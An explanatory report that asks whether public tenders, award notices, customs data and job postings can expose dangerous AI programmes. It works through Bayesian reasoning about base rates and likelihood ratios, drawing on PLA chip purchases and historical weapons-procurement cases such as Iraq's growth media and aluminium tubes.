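# Can public procurement and trade records reveal dangerous AI programmes?

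## The question, the records and the programmes at issue

Procurement and trade records are the paperwork of ordinary buying and hiring, such as invitations to bid, contract award notices, customs declarations and job advertisements. Governments and companies produce them for their own commercial and legal reasons. Outsiders can read many of them, and analysts have searched them for signs of secret weapons programmes. Since at least 2024, researchers have also proposed searching them for signs of dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) programmes. A dangerous AI programme here means an organised effort to build AI whose capabilities could cause mass harm.

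In May 2025 a research laboratory of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, asked suppliers for sixteen of Nvidia's H100 AI processors. The United States restricts their export to China. McFaul and Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describe the request in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. The laboratory wanted the chips for "electromagnetic-characterization modeling and infrared-characterization modeling", using two existing Chinese language models, DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B.

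The laboratory certainly wanted these particular chips and was willing to name a restricted American product in a public document. The stated purpose probably concerns how objects appear to radar and heat sensors, which matters for finding targets and for hiding them. The quantity fits that purpose. A model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and one H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so two or three chips can run it. Sixteen chips would let several people run and adjust such models at once.

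The request does not show whether any supplier delivered the chips or how many the laboratory already had. Sixteen chips could be its whole stock or a small addition to thousands. McFaul and Bresnick say that their documents do not let them assess the scale on which the PLA uses American chips. The request is also one of many. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports that PLA units and academies sought specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025. The US Department of Defense buys in much the same way. In May 2026 it posted a tender titled *High-Performance GPU Compute Services (H100 or Equivalent/Better)*, and a foreign analyst would have the same difficulty interpreting it.

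### Four kinds of record

A tender, or request for proposal, is a public invitation to bid for a contract. It is issued before the purchase and states what the buyer wants. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They explain that the PLA publishes requests to reach commercial companies that have not worked with it before. A buyer has to be specific to get useful bids from companies it doesn't know. Classified purchases do not appear in these documents.

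Tenders are usually free to read when published, but they do not always stay available. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, so later readers depend on whoever saved copies. Commercial firms hold some of those copies. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), written for the data company WireScreen, drew on more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records. WireScreen releases the full report on request. American records are easier to access. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) used keywords such as "LLM" (large language model) and "AI agent" to search two official databases, SAM.gov and USAspending.gov.

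After choosing a supplier, the buyer may publish an award notice that names the winner and often gives the price, which helps losing bidders and auditors check the decision. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) gathered 2,857 such notices from the PLA for *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, and 2,090 of them gave a contract value. They could also extract the names of competing bidders and the amounts bid. Exovera's *China's Procurement of Restricted Nvidia AI Chips* includes a civilian example, in which the Guangdong Institute of Intelligent Science and Technology obtained ten H100s in April 2024 through a contract with Shenzhen Junzheng Technology.

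An award is firmer evidence than a request because a named company has agreed to supply the goods, though suppliers can still fail to deliver. Public documents sometimes also record a completed purchase. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*, citing Reuters, reports that the Harbin Institute of Technology completed the purchase of a system with eight Nvidia A100s, an older AI chip, in July 2025. Even a completed purchase doesn't show how the system is used. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) makes this distinction for government AI in general, where procurement shows stated adoption but is a poorer guide to what officials routinely do with the software.

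Importers and exporters must by law declare their goods to customs authorities, which hold the full declarations. Each state decides what to release, and the data become available only after the goods have moved. Versino, Cojazzi and Contini, in *Understanding nuclear trade*, divide the released data into two forms, shipment-level data and national totals. Shipment-level data can include a description of the goods, their quantity, value and date, and the names of the parties. Private companies mostly sell these data by subscription, and only some countries permit their release. National totals add up all shipments of one category between two countries over a month or a year. International organisations and statistical offices offer them free or cheaply; the United Nations database Comtrade, for instance, covers about 150 reporting countries. In the European Union and elsewhere, confidentiality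 rules withhold figures that would reveal a single shipment.

An analyst searching customs data needs the right HS code, the number that the international Harmonized System assigns to a type of good. The system has about 5,000 commodity groups, and many are broad. Versino and colleagues give the example of pressure transducers, which measure gas pressure in uranium enrichment plants but also in chemical works and chip factories. Pressure transducers are therefore dual-use items, meaning goods with both civilian and weapons uses. Their six-digit code, 9026.20, also covers ordinary pressure gauges.

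Hiring notices are the least formal of the four. Employers usually post them before the work begins or while it is growing, and anyone can read them on employers' websites or job boards. Data companies collect postings in bulk and sell access. No authority requires an employer to advertise, and a secret project can recruit by approaching people directly. AI jobs are also hard to classify. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, a June 2026 data brief for CSET, Rathinam and Kinoshita point out that existing measures often lump together AI-related jobs with very different skill requirements, and they try to isolate the people who develop AI.

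### What a large AI project consumes

Developers train a model by passing large amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters until its outputs improve. Running the finished model, called inference, leaves the parameters unchanged. Both tasks consist mainly of huge numbers of simple calculations, and an AI chip is a processor that does many of them in parallel. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. The research organisation Epoch AI defines this unit in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100.

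A short calculation shows why numbers matter so much. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draft a treaty that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Their timetable implies that each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so that

training time in seconds = total operations ÷ (number of chips × 10¹⁵).

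Ten thousand H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations in 10⁵ seconds, a little over a day, while sixteen need about two years. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations by the same paper's figures, which would take the PLA laboratory's sixteen chips about eight years. The draft treaty would require monitoring for any cluster larger than sixteen H100-equivalents, the same number the laboratory requested. Scher and colleagues price sixteen H100-equivalents at about $500,000.

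The leading developers use far more chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.25 to 2.2 million, and that SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers it covers, was using about 615,000. These totals include chips that serve customers. Research and training took roughly half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025.

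That many chips need a great deal of electricity. Ten thousand H100s and the servers around them draw about 10 megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, which had about 1,037 megawatts of computing hardware in November 2026. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

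The organisation that uses AI chips is often not the one that bought them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they use. Someone who searched purchase records only for OpenAI's name would badly underestimate how much computing power it uses.

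Skilled people are scarce too, though estimates of their number depend on who is counted. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers tens of thousands a reasonable figure for the researchers relevant to frontier development. The paper's range runs from thousands, counting only technical staff at leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives hundreds to thousands, including experts in chip design and manufacture. The difference matters for hiring data because a watcher might follow two thousand careers by name but could hardly follow fifty thousand.

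### Three kinds of programme

These quantities describe very large training projects. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, define large-scale computing as thousands of AI chips running for multiple months. They worry that the resulting systems could make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, or could escape human control. Such a project can be dangerous without being secret. OpenAI and Google announce theirs, so nobody needs trade records to learn that they exist. Records would be useful for detecting an undeclared project, or a declared one that is much larger than its owner admits.

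Military AI systems use models for tasks such as finding targets, planning operations or steering groups of drones. An armed force may build them on models that commercial companies have already trained, as the PLA laboratory proposed to do, in which case it needs far fewer chips. The danger depends heavily on what the system controls. Software that translates documents for a headquarters could begin with the same model and server as software that selects targets.

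Work aimed at a specific harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, is defined by its purpose and may be very small. A group attempting to make a biological weapon might use an existing AI model for advice and spend most of its money on laboratory equipment. One planning cyberattacks might buy nothing more unusual than rented computing time. A search for large chip orders would miss programmes like these.

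Having the inputs for any of these programmes does not show that an organisation has a dangerous capability or intends to use it. Inputs include chips, electricity and staff. A capability is a working system that can do the harmful task, and many well-equipped projects never produce one. Intention is a decision by people, and equipment is a poor guide to it. In March 2025, for example, a military unit in Anhui Province sought a cyber range, a practice network for computer security, with functions that included "intelligent attack". McFaul and Bresnick read the document as evidence that the PLA is exploring AI for offensive cyber operations, which seems fair. But armed forces also rehearse attacks to train their defenders, and a purchase of this kind would serve either purpose. Procurement records bear most directly on inputs, so drawing conclusions about capability or intention from them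 requires further evidence or an assumption.

### The argument in five premises

Some researchers support using such records. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, include customs data and financial intelligence among ten ways to detect violations of an AI treaty. They argue that a surge in imports of advanced chips, far beyond what a region's declared facilities need, would indicate non-compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that covert AI projects are expensive and might leave "a substantial money trail". Scher and colleagues also argue that even classified government programmes will probably have obtained their chips through traceable channels at some point.

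These authors mostly have in mind governments or treaty inspectors, who could demand a manufacturer's sales ledger or a bank's reports. The claim that public records can reveal a dangerous programme is harder to support, because the reader has only what others chose to release. It rests on five premises, all of which must hold for the same programme. Suppose, for illustration, that four in five programmes satisfied the first premise, and that four in five of those remaining satisfied each later one. Only about a third would satisfy all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The following sections test the premises against the history of weapons programmes and research on AI procurement and chip trade.

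1. The programme must acquire something distinctive. For a large training project the obvious candidates are AI chips by the thousand, the power equipment to run them and rare specialists. The premise is harder to state for a small programme, or for one that already owns what it needs.

2. The acquisition enters a record that outsiders can read. Somebody has to write the purchase down, and somebody has to release the document in a form that still identifies the buyer or the goods. A cloud rental under a private contract may satisfy neither condition.

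3. The record separates the programme from ordinary activity. Universities, banks and hospitals buy AI chips as well, so what counts is how much more often dangerous programmes leave a given record than harmless buyers do, a comparison that statisticians express as a likelihood ratio.

4. The signal survives attempts to hide it. Wasil and colleagues name several evasions themselves, among them shell companies, older chips and local manufacture. A programme that knows who reads the records can also change how it buys.

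5. The signal comes early enough, and is firm enough, to act on. Wasil and colleagues want "early and reliable warning signs", where early means before the violator gains a meaningful advantage and reliable means that violations would very probably come to light. Somebody deciding on sanctions or an inspection needs reliability of another sort too, namely few false alarms. The two demands pull against each other. A tender arrives before the chips do, when there is still time to stop a sale, but it proves only a wish. By the time a customs record shows that the goods have crossed a border, the buyer may already have them running.

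## How much a single record should change a belief

Two numbers determine how far a procurement or trade record should raise an outsider's suspicion. The first is the base rate, the share of organisations under examination that run a dangerous programme. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the record is among those organisations as among the rest. If 80% of organisations with a dangerous programme leave a certain kind of record and 10% of the others do too, the ratio is 8. A record with a ratio of 1 is equally common in both groups, so finding it should not change the outsider's suspicion.

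Bayes' rule combines the two. It is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 20% makes odds of 1 to 4:

odds after seeing the record = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Alan Turing calls this the factor principle in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a Second World War paper that stayed secret for decades, and writes that nearly all uses of probability in codebreaking depend on it. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes later tests at the CIA in which analysts judged only the likelihood ratios and a computer did the multiplying. Given a troop movement, for example, the analysts estimated how probable it would be if war were coming and how probable it would be if not. An analyst can treat a tender for AI chips in the same way.

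### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose 5 of 1,000 institutions run a dangerous programme, and a tender for a large batch of AI chips appears for 80% of those 5 and 10% of the other 995. On average, this indicator flags 4 institutions with a dangerous programme and 99.5 without one. A flagged institution therefore has a 4 in 103.5 chance, or about 3.9%, of running a dangerous programme.

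The odds form gives the same answer. The odds start at 5 to 995, or 1 to 199. Multiplying by 8 makes them 8 to 199, which is a probability of 8/207, or about 3.9%. The tender has raised the probability almost eightfold from 0.5%, but the suspicion is still wrong about 25 times in 26.

If hiring notices for engineers who train large models appear at the same two rates as the tender, and independently of it, about 3.2 programmes and 10 innocent institutions show both indicators. The odds rise to 64 to 199 and the probability to about 24%. But requiring both indicators misses more programmes, nearly two of the five.

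The 80% is the chance that a guilty institution is flagged, but people often mistake it for the chance that a flagged institution is guilty. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives an example from software that detects AI-written essays. If only 1% of essays are AI-written, and a detector catches 95% of them, only about 16% of the essays it flags may be AI-written.

American bank reports show the gap on a national scale. Banks and some other businesses must report any customer's cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. The US tax authority, the IRS (2026), describes such filings as vital to its criminal investigations. It reports that its investigators checked 94% of their cases against them, and that 66.8% of new investigations in fiscal 2025 had a main subject with a cash report on file. But GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit for the US Congress, counted about 167 million cash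 reports for 2014–2023 and found that law enforcement agencies had opened about 5.4% of them in the central database. (Agencies open reports on innocent people too, so 5.4% is not a measure of guilt.) Presumably few people with cash reports are suspects, even though such reports are common among suspects. Only 11.7% of the IRS investigations began with a filing of any kind, so the filings seem to be most useful once investigators already have a name.

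### When records are not independent

The step from 3.9% to 24% is valid only if the two indicators are independent. Turing's condition is that knowing one piece of evidence must not make another more likely, either among the true cases or the false ones.

A tender, an award notice and a news story may all describe one purchase. An analyst who counted each as a separate indicator with a ratio of 8 would reach odds of 512 to 199, a probability of 72%. But after a tender, an award and a news story follow about as often for a hospital as for a weapons laboratory, so their ratios are close to 1 and the probability should stay near 3.9%. The award makes the purchase more certain but is almost no evidence of what the buyer wants the chips for.

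Dependence is harder to notice when the records describe separate events with a common cause. An ordinary AI company that is growing will order chips and hire engineers. Suppose half of the innocent institutions with a chip tender also post the hiring notices, instead of one in ten. Among institutions that have ordered chips, the notices then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.6 (80% divided by 50%), and the probability rises to 6% instead of 24%.

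Zlotnick found the same problem in warnings of war. When a large country has threatened a small neighbour for months, moving troops to the border adds little evidence that it will invade, though the move looks decisive in hindsight. The threats have already ruled out a peaceful reading of events, and the only plausible alternative to invasion is extreme pressure without invasion. Troops at the border are almost as likely under that alternative, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. Similarly, once earlier records have established that an institution is a serious AI laboratory, another chip order is weak evidence of whether it is a dangerous one. A document that bears on purpose, such as a request for software to attack computer networks, would add more evidence than another sign of size.

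### What a missing record is worth

Bayes' rule also applies when a record is absent. The likelihood ratio is then the share of dangerous programmes that leave no record, divided by the share of innocent institutions that leave none.

Suppose that 20% of dangerous programmes leave a visible tender, that 2% of innocent institutions do too, and that the analyst begins with a 10% suspicion. Finding a tender would multiply the odds by 10 and raise the suspicion to about 53%. Finding none would multiply the odds by 80/98, or about 0.82, and lower the suspicion only to about 8.3%, because most programmes would have left no tender anyway. If 80% of programmes and 10% of innocent institutions left some other indicator, its absence would lower the same 10% suspicion to 2.4%.

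The reason a record is absent matters too. In the chapter "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) advises intelligence analysts to list what they should expect to see if a hypothesis were true. For each missing item, they should ask whether the event never happened, is not normally observable, is being concealed, or was missed because nobody looked. He cites the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's failure to bark was the vital clue, because the dog would have barked at a stranger. A search today for the Chinese military requests that Probasco and colleagues studied would also find nothing, but only because the requests have gone offline.

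Several fruitless searches together are also weaker evidence than they seem. If they were independent, ten searches of the kind just described would lower a 10% suspicion to about 1.4%. But a programme that keeps one purchase out of public view probably keeps the others out too, in which case ten searches provide little more evidence than one. Deliberate deception weakens that evidence further. Heuer warns against rejecting the possibility of deception merely because there is no sign of it, since a well-planned deception would leave none in plain sight.

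### Why a necessary input can be a poor indicator

Statisticians describe an indicator by its sensitivity, the share of true cases that it catches, and its specificity, the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone. The chip tender in the worked example has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Its diagnostic value is its power to separate the two groups, which the likelihood ratio measures:

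likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity).

When programmes are rare, specificity matters much more than sensitivity, as a comparison of five invented indicators for the same 1,000 institutions shows.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Programmes caught, of 5 | Innocents flagged, of 995 | Chance that a flagged institution is a true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 5 | 498 | 1.0% |
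| 80% | 90% | 4 | 100 | 3.9% |
| 100% | 90% | 5 | 100 | 4.8% |
| 80% | 99% | 4 | 10 | 29% |
| 20% | 99.8% | 1 | 2 | 33% |

Catching every programme instead of four in five barely raises the probability that a flag is correct. Cutting the false alarms from 100 to 10 raises that probability from 3.9% to 29%. The indicator in the last row gives the most reliable flags but misses four out of five programmes.

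AI chips in general belong in the first row. Every large training project needs them, so their sensitivity is close to 100%, but many universities, banks and cloud companies have them too. If half of all institutions own some, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the suspicion rises from 0.5% to 1%. Heuer compares such evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has.

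A chip record becomes more specific if the analyst sets a minimum quantity. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about a hundred H100s, but only 335 to 1,325 draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for ten thousand. A search limited to sites above 10 megawatts has far fewer innocent sites to exclude, but it cannot find smaller programmes. Koopmanschap and Barten also describe Joshua Clymer's program for finding data centres in satellite images. In the available sample, it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed every site below, so its average sensitivity would mislead anyone worried about small sites. The American cash reports involve the same choice of threshold. GAO calculates that raising the $10,000 limit in line with inflation since 1972, to about $72,880, would have removed at least 90% of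 the reports each year.

A search for one customs code can miss some of the goods it is meant to find and pick up ordinary ones, such as pressure gauges. In *Improving Strategic Trade Detection and Classification through Machine Learning*, Nelson (2021), a former nuclear trade analyst at the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains that exporters may ship one controlled product under many codes. Because of these errors, *Nuclear Trade Atlas 2016-2020* attaches probabilities to codes instead of treating them as proof.

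Evidence about a necessary input is much better for clearing a suspect than for identifying one. An institution with no access to AI chips cannot be running a large training project. But an analyst who finds no record of a purchase cannot conclude that the institution has no access, because it may be renting chips.

### The case for adding up weak signals

Many weak records can together be convincing. Codebreakers sometimes had to multiply thousands of small factors, so Turing replaced multiplication with the addition of logarithms and measured evidence in decibans. Adding ten decibans multiplies the odds by ten. Each of the 1,000 institutions starts 23 decibans below even odds, and an indicator with a ratio of 8 adds 9. A weak signal, one and a half times as common among programmes as elsewhere, adds less than 2. Thirteen such signals, if independent, would bring an institution almost to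 even odds.

The closest test comes from nuclear trade. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) describes a project by two American non-profits, C4ADS and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Analysts began with 55 Pakistani companies and institutions that the US or Japanese government had already linked to Pakistan's nuclear programme. They used shipment records to identify these organisations' foreign suppliers, then looked for the suppliers' other Pakistani customers. This produced 3,080 new names. The US Department of Commerce keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations under export restrictions, and during the project it added at least six companies that the analysts had ranked as high risk.

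The project also trained a model on shipments by companies with no reported link to a weapons programme, so that it would flag shipments that looked different. It produced 50 leads from 4.3 million rows of trade data, and at least four of the companies it identified later appeared on the Entity List. One lead was a company about half an hour from a known enrichment plant. It had imported lathes, ball bearings, heat exchangers and valves, and the analysts found no trace of its operations online or in company registers. None of these facts would mean much by itself. The company had no recorded trade with any known suspect, but the United States later acted against two of its foreign suppliers.

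The results, six names out of 3,080 and four out of 50, show that combined trade records can lead analysts to companies that later interest a government. These figures are not success rates, because a government lists companies slowly and for its own reasons, so some of the other leads may also have been right, and a listing does not prove guilt. Nor do they show how many companies the method missed. Arterburn and colleagues found that screening by product code alone was of little use for finding new suspects.

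### Three objections and the replies to them

The base rate is unknown. Even for nuclear weapons, which states have pursued for eighty years, Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, conclude that analysts lack the data to set probabilities with confidence. A model's scores can also reflect a wrong base rate. Nelson proposes training a model to recognise shipments of controlled goods. Because these shipments are rare, the method adds artificial examples to bring their number closer to that of other shipments. If the two groups end up equal in size, a score of 90% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. But if only one real shipment in 1,000 contains the controlled good, the true probability after such a score is below 1%.

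One way to handle an uncertain starting probability is to calculate with a range. If between 1 and 20 of the 1,000 institutions run a programme, an institution that shows both independent indicators has a 6% to 57% probability of running one. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) formalises this approach for arms inspections, where data for the starting probabilities are sparse or missing, and reports that the results can still inform decisions. Turing's answer was that strong evidence outweighs a bad guess. In one example from his paper, the starting probability of a pattern in a cipher is an admitted guess of 1 in 5 million, but three messages that show the pattern multiply the odds by about 300 million, to about 60 to 1. Procurement records are much weaker evidence, so the starting guess still matters for them.

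A rough figure is enough for some decisions. The base rate does not affect the order in which to investigate institutions, as long as it is the same for all of them. Whether to investigate at all depends on how bad a false alarm would be compared with a miss. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which revisits the attack on Pearl Harbor, makes this comparison after updating on each signal as it arrives. At a probability of 24%, the odds are about 1 to 3, so acting makes sense if missing a programme would be more than about three times as bad as acting against an innocent institution. Missing a programme is easily that much worse than wasting an afternoon on company registers, but it may not be that much worse than imposing sanctions on an innocent institution.

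A second objection is that analysts have few confirmed cases from which to estimate the likelihood ratios. The Pakistani project had 55 known names to start from, and Arterburn and colleagues still caution that such lists are not a representative sample. The lists contain buyers who got caught, so a method built on them will tend to find similar buyers. Analysts of dangerous AI programmes do not have even a list like that. Zlotnick replied to critics of invented numbers that analysts disagree just as much when they use words, only less visibly. That is true, but it doesn't make the numbers right. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, an account by CIA analysts who applied the method to real problems, reports many limitations and describes the results on the Middle East as less satisfying than those of its two other studies.

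Specificity concerns innocent institutions, so an analyst can estimate it by counting how many ordinary universities, hospitals and companies leave a given record, even with no confirmed programme to study. It matters most when programmes are rare, which makes it more useful to know than sensitivity. Sensitivity remains a guess, because although openly declared AI projects offer some guidance, a secret project would probably buy differently.

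The third objection is that the people who read the records may be biased. Heuer observes that most analysts choose the answer they suspect is right, check whether the evidence supports it and stop there, although most of that evidence would support other answers too. American analysts read Iraq's orders for aluminium tubes in much this way before the 2003 invasion. Bayes' rule doesn't correct this bias, because the same analyst estimates the likelihood ratios. The bias can also lead analysts to dismiss evidence of a real threat. Zlotnick points out that an analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never be so foolish as to put missiles in Cuba would also have disbelieved the refugees who reported seeing them.

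Heuer's remedy is to test rival explanations side by side. The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then judges how well each item fits each hypothesis. The analyst discards items that fit all of them, tries to disprove each hypothesis, and keeps the one with the least evidence against it. Heuer calls the procedure "proven", but he is its advocate. *Applying Epistemology to Analysis* (Niemoczynski, 2025) describes Heuer's work as still widely influential, which does not show that the procedure is accurate. The table also cannot include an explanation that nobody has thought of, a danger Turing had already pointed out in the cipher example.

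The Chinese military laboratory's request for sixteen H100s shows how the procedure might work. The laboratory may have wanted a small server to run existing models, or it may have been adding to a large hidden cluster or buying for another unit. The most striking fact about the document, that it requests restricted American chips, fits all three explanations and so does not help to distinguish them. The laboratory named two models that sixteen chips are enough to run, which favours the small server, though a buyer with a hidden cluster could name them too. A new power connection of several megawatts at the laboratory's address would be hard to reconcile with a small server, so it would be more useful to look for that next than for another chip tender.

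## What weapons purchases revealed, and where they misled

Purchases have helped governments uncover secret weapons programmes, but have also led them to believe in programmes that did not exist. In four well-documented cases the truth later became known: Iraq's imports of bacterial growth media, the aluminium tubes that Iraq and North Korea each tried to buy, and the centrifuge parts that a Pakistani scientist's network sold to Libya. These cases are not a fair sample, because purchases that nobody noticed and most suspicions that came to nothing have no published history. They therefore cannot show how often inferences from purchases are right.

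### Iraq's growth media

Growth media are the nutrient mixtures in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use them to diagnose infections, and a biological weapons programme needs them to grow agents such as anthrax. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up any biological weapons, and UN inspectors from the Special Commission (UNSCOM) checked its declarations. Iraq said it had never had an offensive programme, only ten people doing defensive research.

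In autumn 1994 UNSCOM tried to draw up a material balance, which compares everything a country acquired with everything it can account for. That December it asked several governments what their companies had sold to Iraq. The news agency JTA, citing intelligence experts quoted in the press, reported that Israel supplied copies of sales records showing that a British company, Oxoid, had sold Iraq 10 tons of growth media in the 1980s. Iraq acknowledged that a state purchasing agency had imported very large quantities of growth media in 1988, but said the agency was buying for hospitals.

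*UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, a digest of the inspectors' reports by the Federation of American Scientists, gives the figures needed to test that explanation.

1. The agency imported nearly 39,000 kilograms of media in 1988 alone.

2. Iraq's own declarations, which were imprecise and kept changing, put the consumption of all its hospitals below 200 kilograms a year.

3. The manufacturer guaranteed the media for four to five years, so hospitals could have used at most about 1,000 kilograms (200 × 5) before the guarantee ran out.

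4. At least 38,000 kilograms, or 97% of the imports, therefore had no hospital use. Iraq's figure for hospital consumption would have had to be nearly 40 times too low to remove the excess.

The packaging was wrong for hospitals too. Opened media spoil quickly, so hospitals usually receive packs of up to a kilogram, but these came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. One large drum held half a year's supply for the whole country. The agency had also bought only a few types of media, and not the ones hospitals use most. Those it bought were suitable for producing anthrax and botulinum toxin, which Iraq's military had studied.

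Iraq called its order of culture media a one-off mistake. A clerical error could explain the huge quantity, and a huge order naturally comes in big drums, so the packaging adds less evidence than it seems to. The types of media ordered are a more independent clue, because a clerk who wrote too many zeros would probably have over-ordered the common hospital media as well.

When UNSCOM confronted Iraq in February 1995, Iraq replied that it had distributed the growth media for medical use, according to Wright (1995), who covered the dispute for the *Los Angeles Times*. Inspectors asked for the media or the paperwork, and Iraq said that the uprisings of 1991 had destroyed both. On 1 July it admitted that it had run an offensive programme and produced large quantities of two agents, but it denied putting them into weapons. Iraq knew by then how much media it had to explain, and the United Nations'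 *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) records that the inspectors strongly suspected it had adjusted its new production figures to account for the missing media.

More came out after General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in August 1995. Ten days later Iraq disclosed that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. The trade records had shown that Iraq was lying about something large, but they could not show that it had made weapons. They also came to light late. By Iraq's later account, its plant at Al Hakam produced 8,425 litres of anthrax in 1990, four years before the inspectors added up Iraq's purchases of growth media.

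Fermenters, the tanks in which the bacteria grow, were harder to trace through trade records. Iraq signed a contract to buy a 5,000-litre fermenter from abroad but could not get an export licence for it. In November 1988 it moved nine smaller ones, with a combined capacity of 14,060 litres, from a veterinary laboratory to Al Hakam, a transfer that customs declarations would not record.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

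A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed in a tube called a rotor, which has to be light and strong. In 2001 American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a strong aluminium alloy, 7075-T6. Export rules covered such tubes because they could be used in centrifuges, and UN resolutions forbade Iraq to import them for any purpose. In June 2001 a shipment from China was stopped in Jordan, which gave analysts tubes to measure.

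The CIA had concluded in April that the tubes had little use except in uranium enrichment. The US Department of Energy (DOE), which employs the government's nuclear experts, disagreed a day later. By May it had found another explanation, which was that Iraq had long used similar tubes as the bodies of 81-millimetre artillery rockets. The DOE Office of Intelligence pointed out that in 1996 Iraq had declared a stock of more than 65,000 such tubes to the UN.

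| Tube | Length (mm) | Inside diameter (mm) | Outside diameter (mm) | Wall (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes Iraq sought in 2001 | 900 | 74.4 | 81 | 3.3 |
| Rocket tubes Iraq declared in 1996 | 900 | 74.4 | 81 | 3.3 |
| Zippe centrifuge rotor (closest version) | 332 | 74.2 | 76.2 | 1 |
| Beams centrifuge rotor | about 900 | 69.85 | 76.2 | 3.175 |
| Iraq's first centrifuge rotor, late 1980s | 651 | 84 | 96 | 6 |

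The CIA pointed out that the inside diameter of the tubes Iraq sought nearly matched a 1950s centrifuge design by the engineer Gernot Zippe, while their length and wall thickness resembled an older American design by Jesse Beams. The rocket tubes matched on every dimension, but no single centrifuge did, and the CIA's analysts could not say which centrifuge design Iraq would follow. The CIA's comparison chart left out the rocket tubes, so it could show only which centrifuge Iraq's tubes most resembled. It also gave Zippe's rotor a wall of 2.8 millimetres, although Zippe told DOE that his walls were never thicker than 1 millimetre.

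DOE accepted that Iraq could turn the tubes into rotors, but only with a great deal of machining and development. Iraq had run a better centrifuge, with a carbon-fibre rotor, before the Gulf War. In one of 31 laboratory tests of the tubes for the CIA, a sample ran at 90,000 revolutions a minute for 65 minutes without visible damage, but a working centrifuge has to keep up that speed for years. Every agency accepted that Iraq could use the tubes in centrifuges, so the tests did not address their dispute, which was about whether Iraq meant to.

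The hardest evidence to explain was the tolerances, the small deviations from each dimension that a buyer will accept. The US Army's experts on conventional weapons said Iraq was demanding more precision than any rocket they knew of required. DOE replied that some of the tolerances were two to five times looser than a rotor would need. Both could be right, since American rocket engineers thought the tubes would make good rockets but were more precise than necessary, as an inexperienced designer might specify. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed this in early 2003. An Iraqi engineer told them his ministry wanted better rockets without a major redesign, so he had tightened the tolerances. The inspectors matched each change the ministry considered to a new request to suppliers.

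Other supposed signs of a nuclear purpose also had ordinary explanations. The CIA thought the price, up to $17.50 a tube, was suspiciously high, but an American manufacturer quoted DOE $19.27 for a similar one. Iraq bought the tubes through front companies, but it also used front companies to buy everyday goods it was allowed to import. Secrecy was about as likely with rockets as with centrifuges, so it barely helped to tell them apart. No one found Iraq trying to buy the tens of thousands of bearings and end caps that so many centrifuges would need.

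Comparing quantities, as with the growth media, would have helped. Iraq made about 10,000 of these rockets a year, so 60,000 tubes were six years' supply. Enriching enough uranium for two bombs a year would have taken 10,000 to 20,000 tubes. The Army's analyst thought 60,000 tubes were too few for rockets, because Iraq could fire that many in a week of fighting. He did not know that Iraq had 160,000 in 1989 and still had about 66,700 in 1996.

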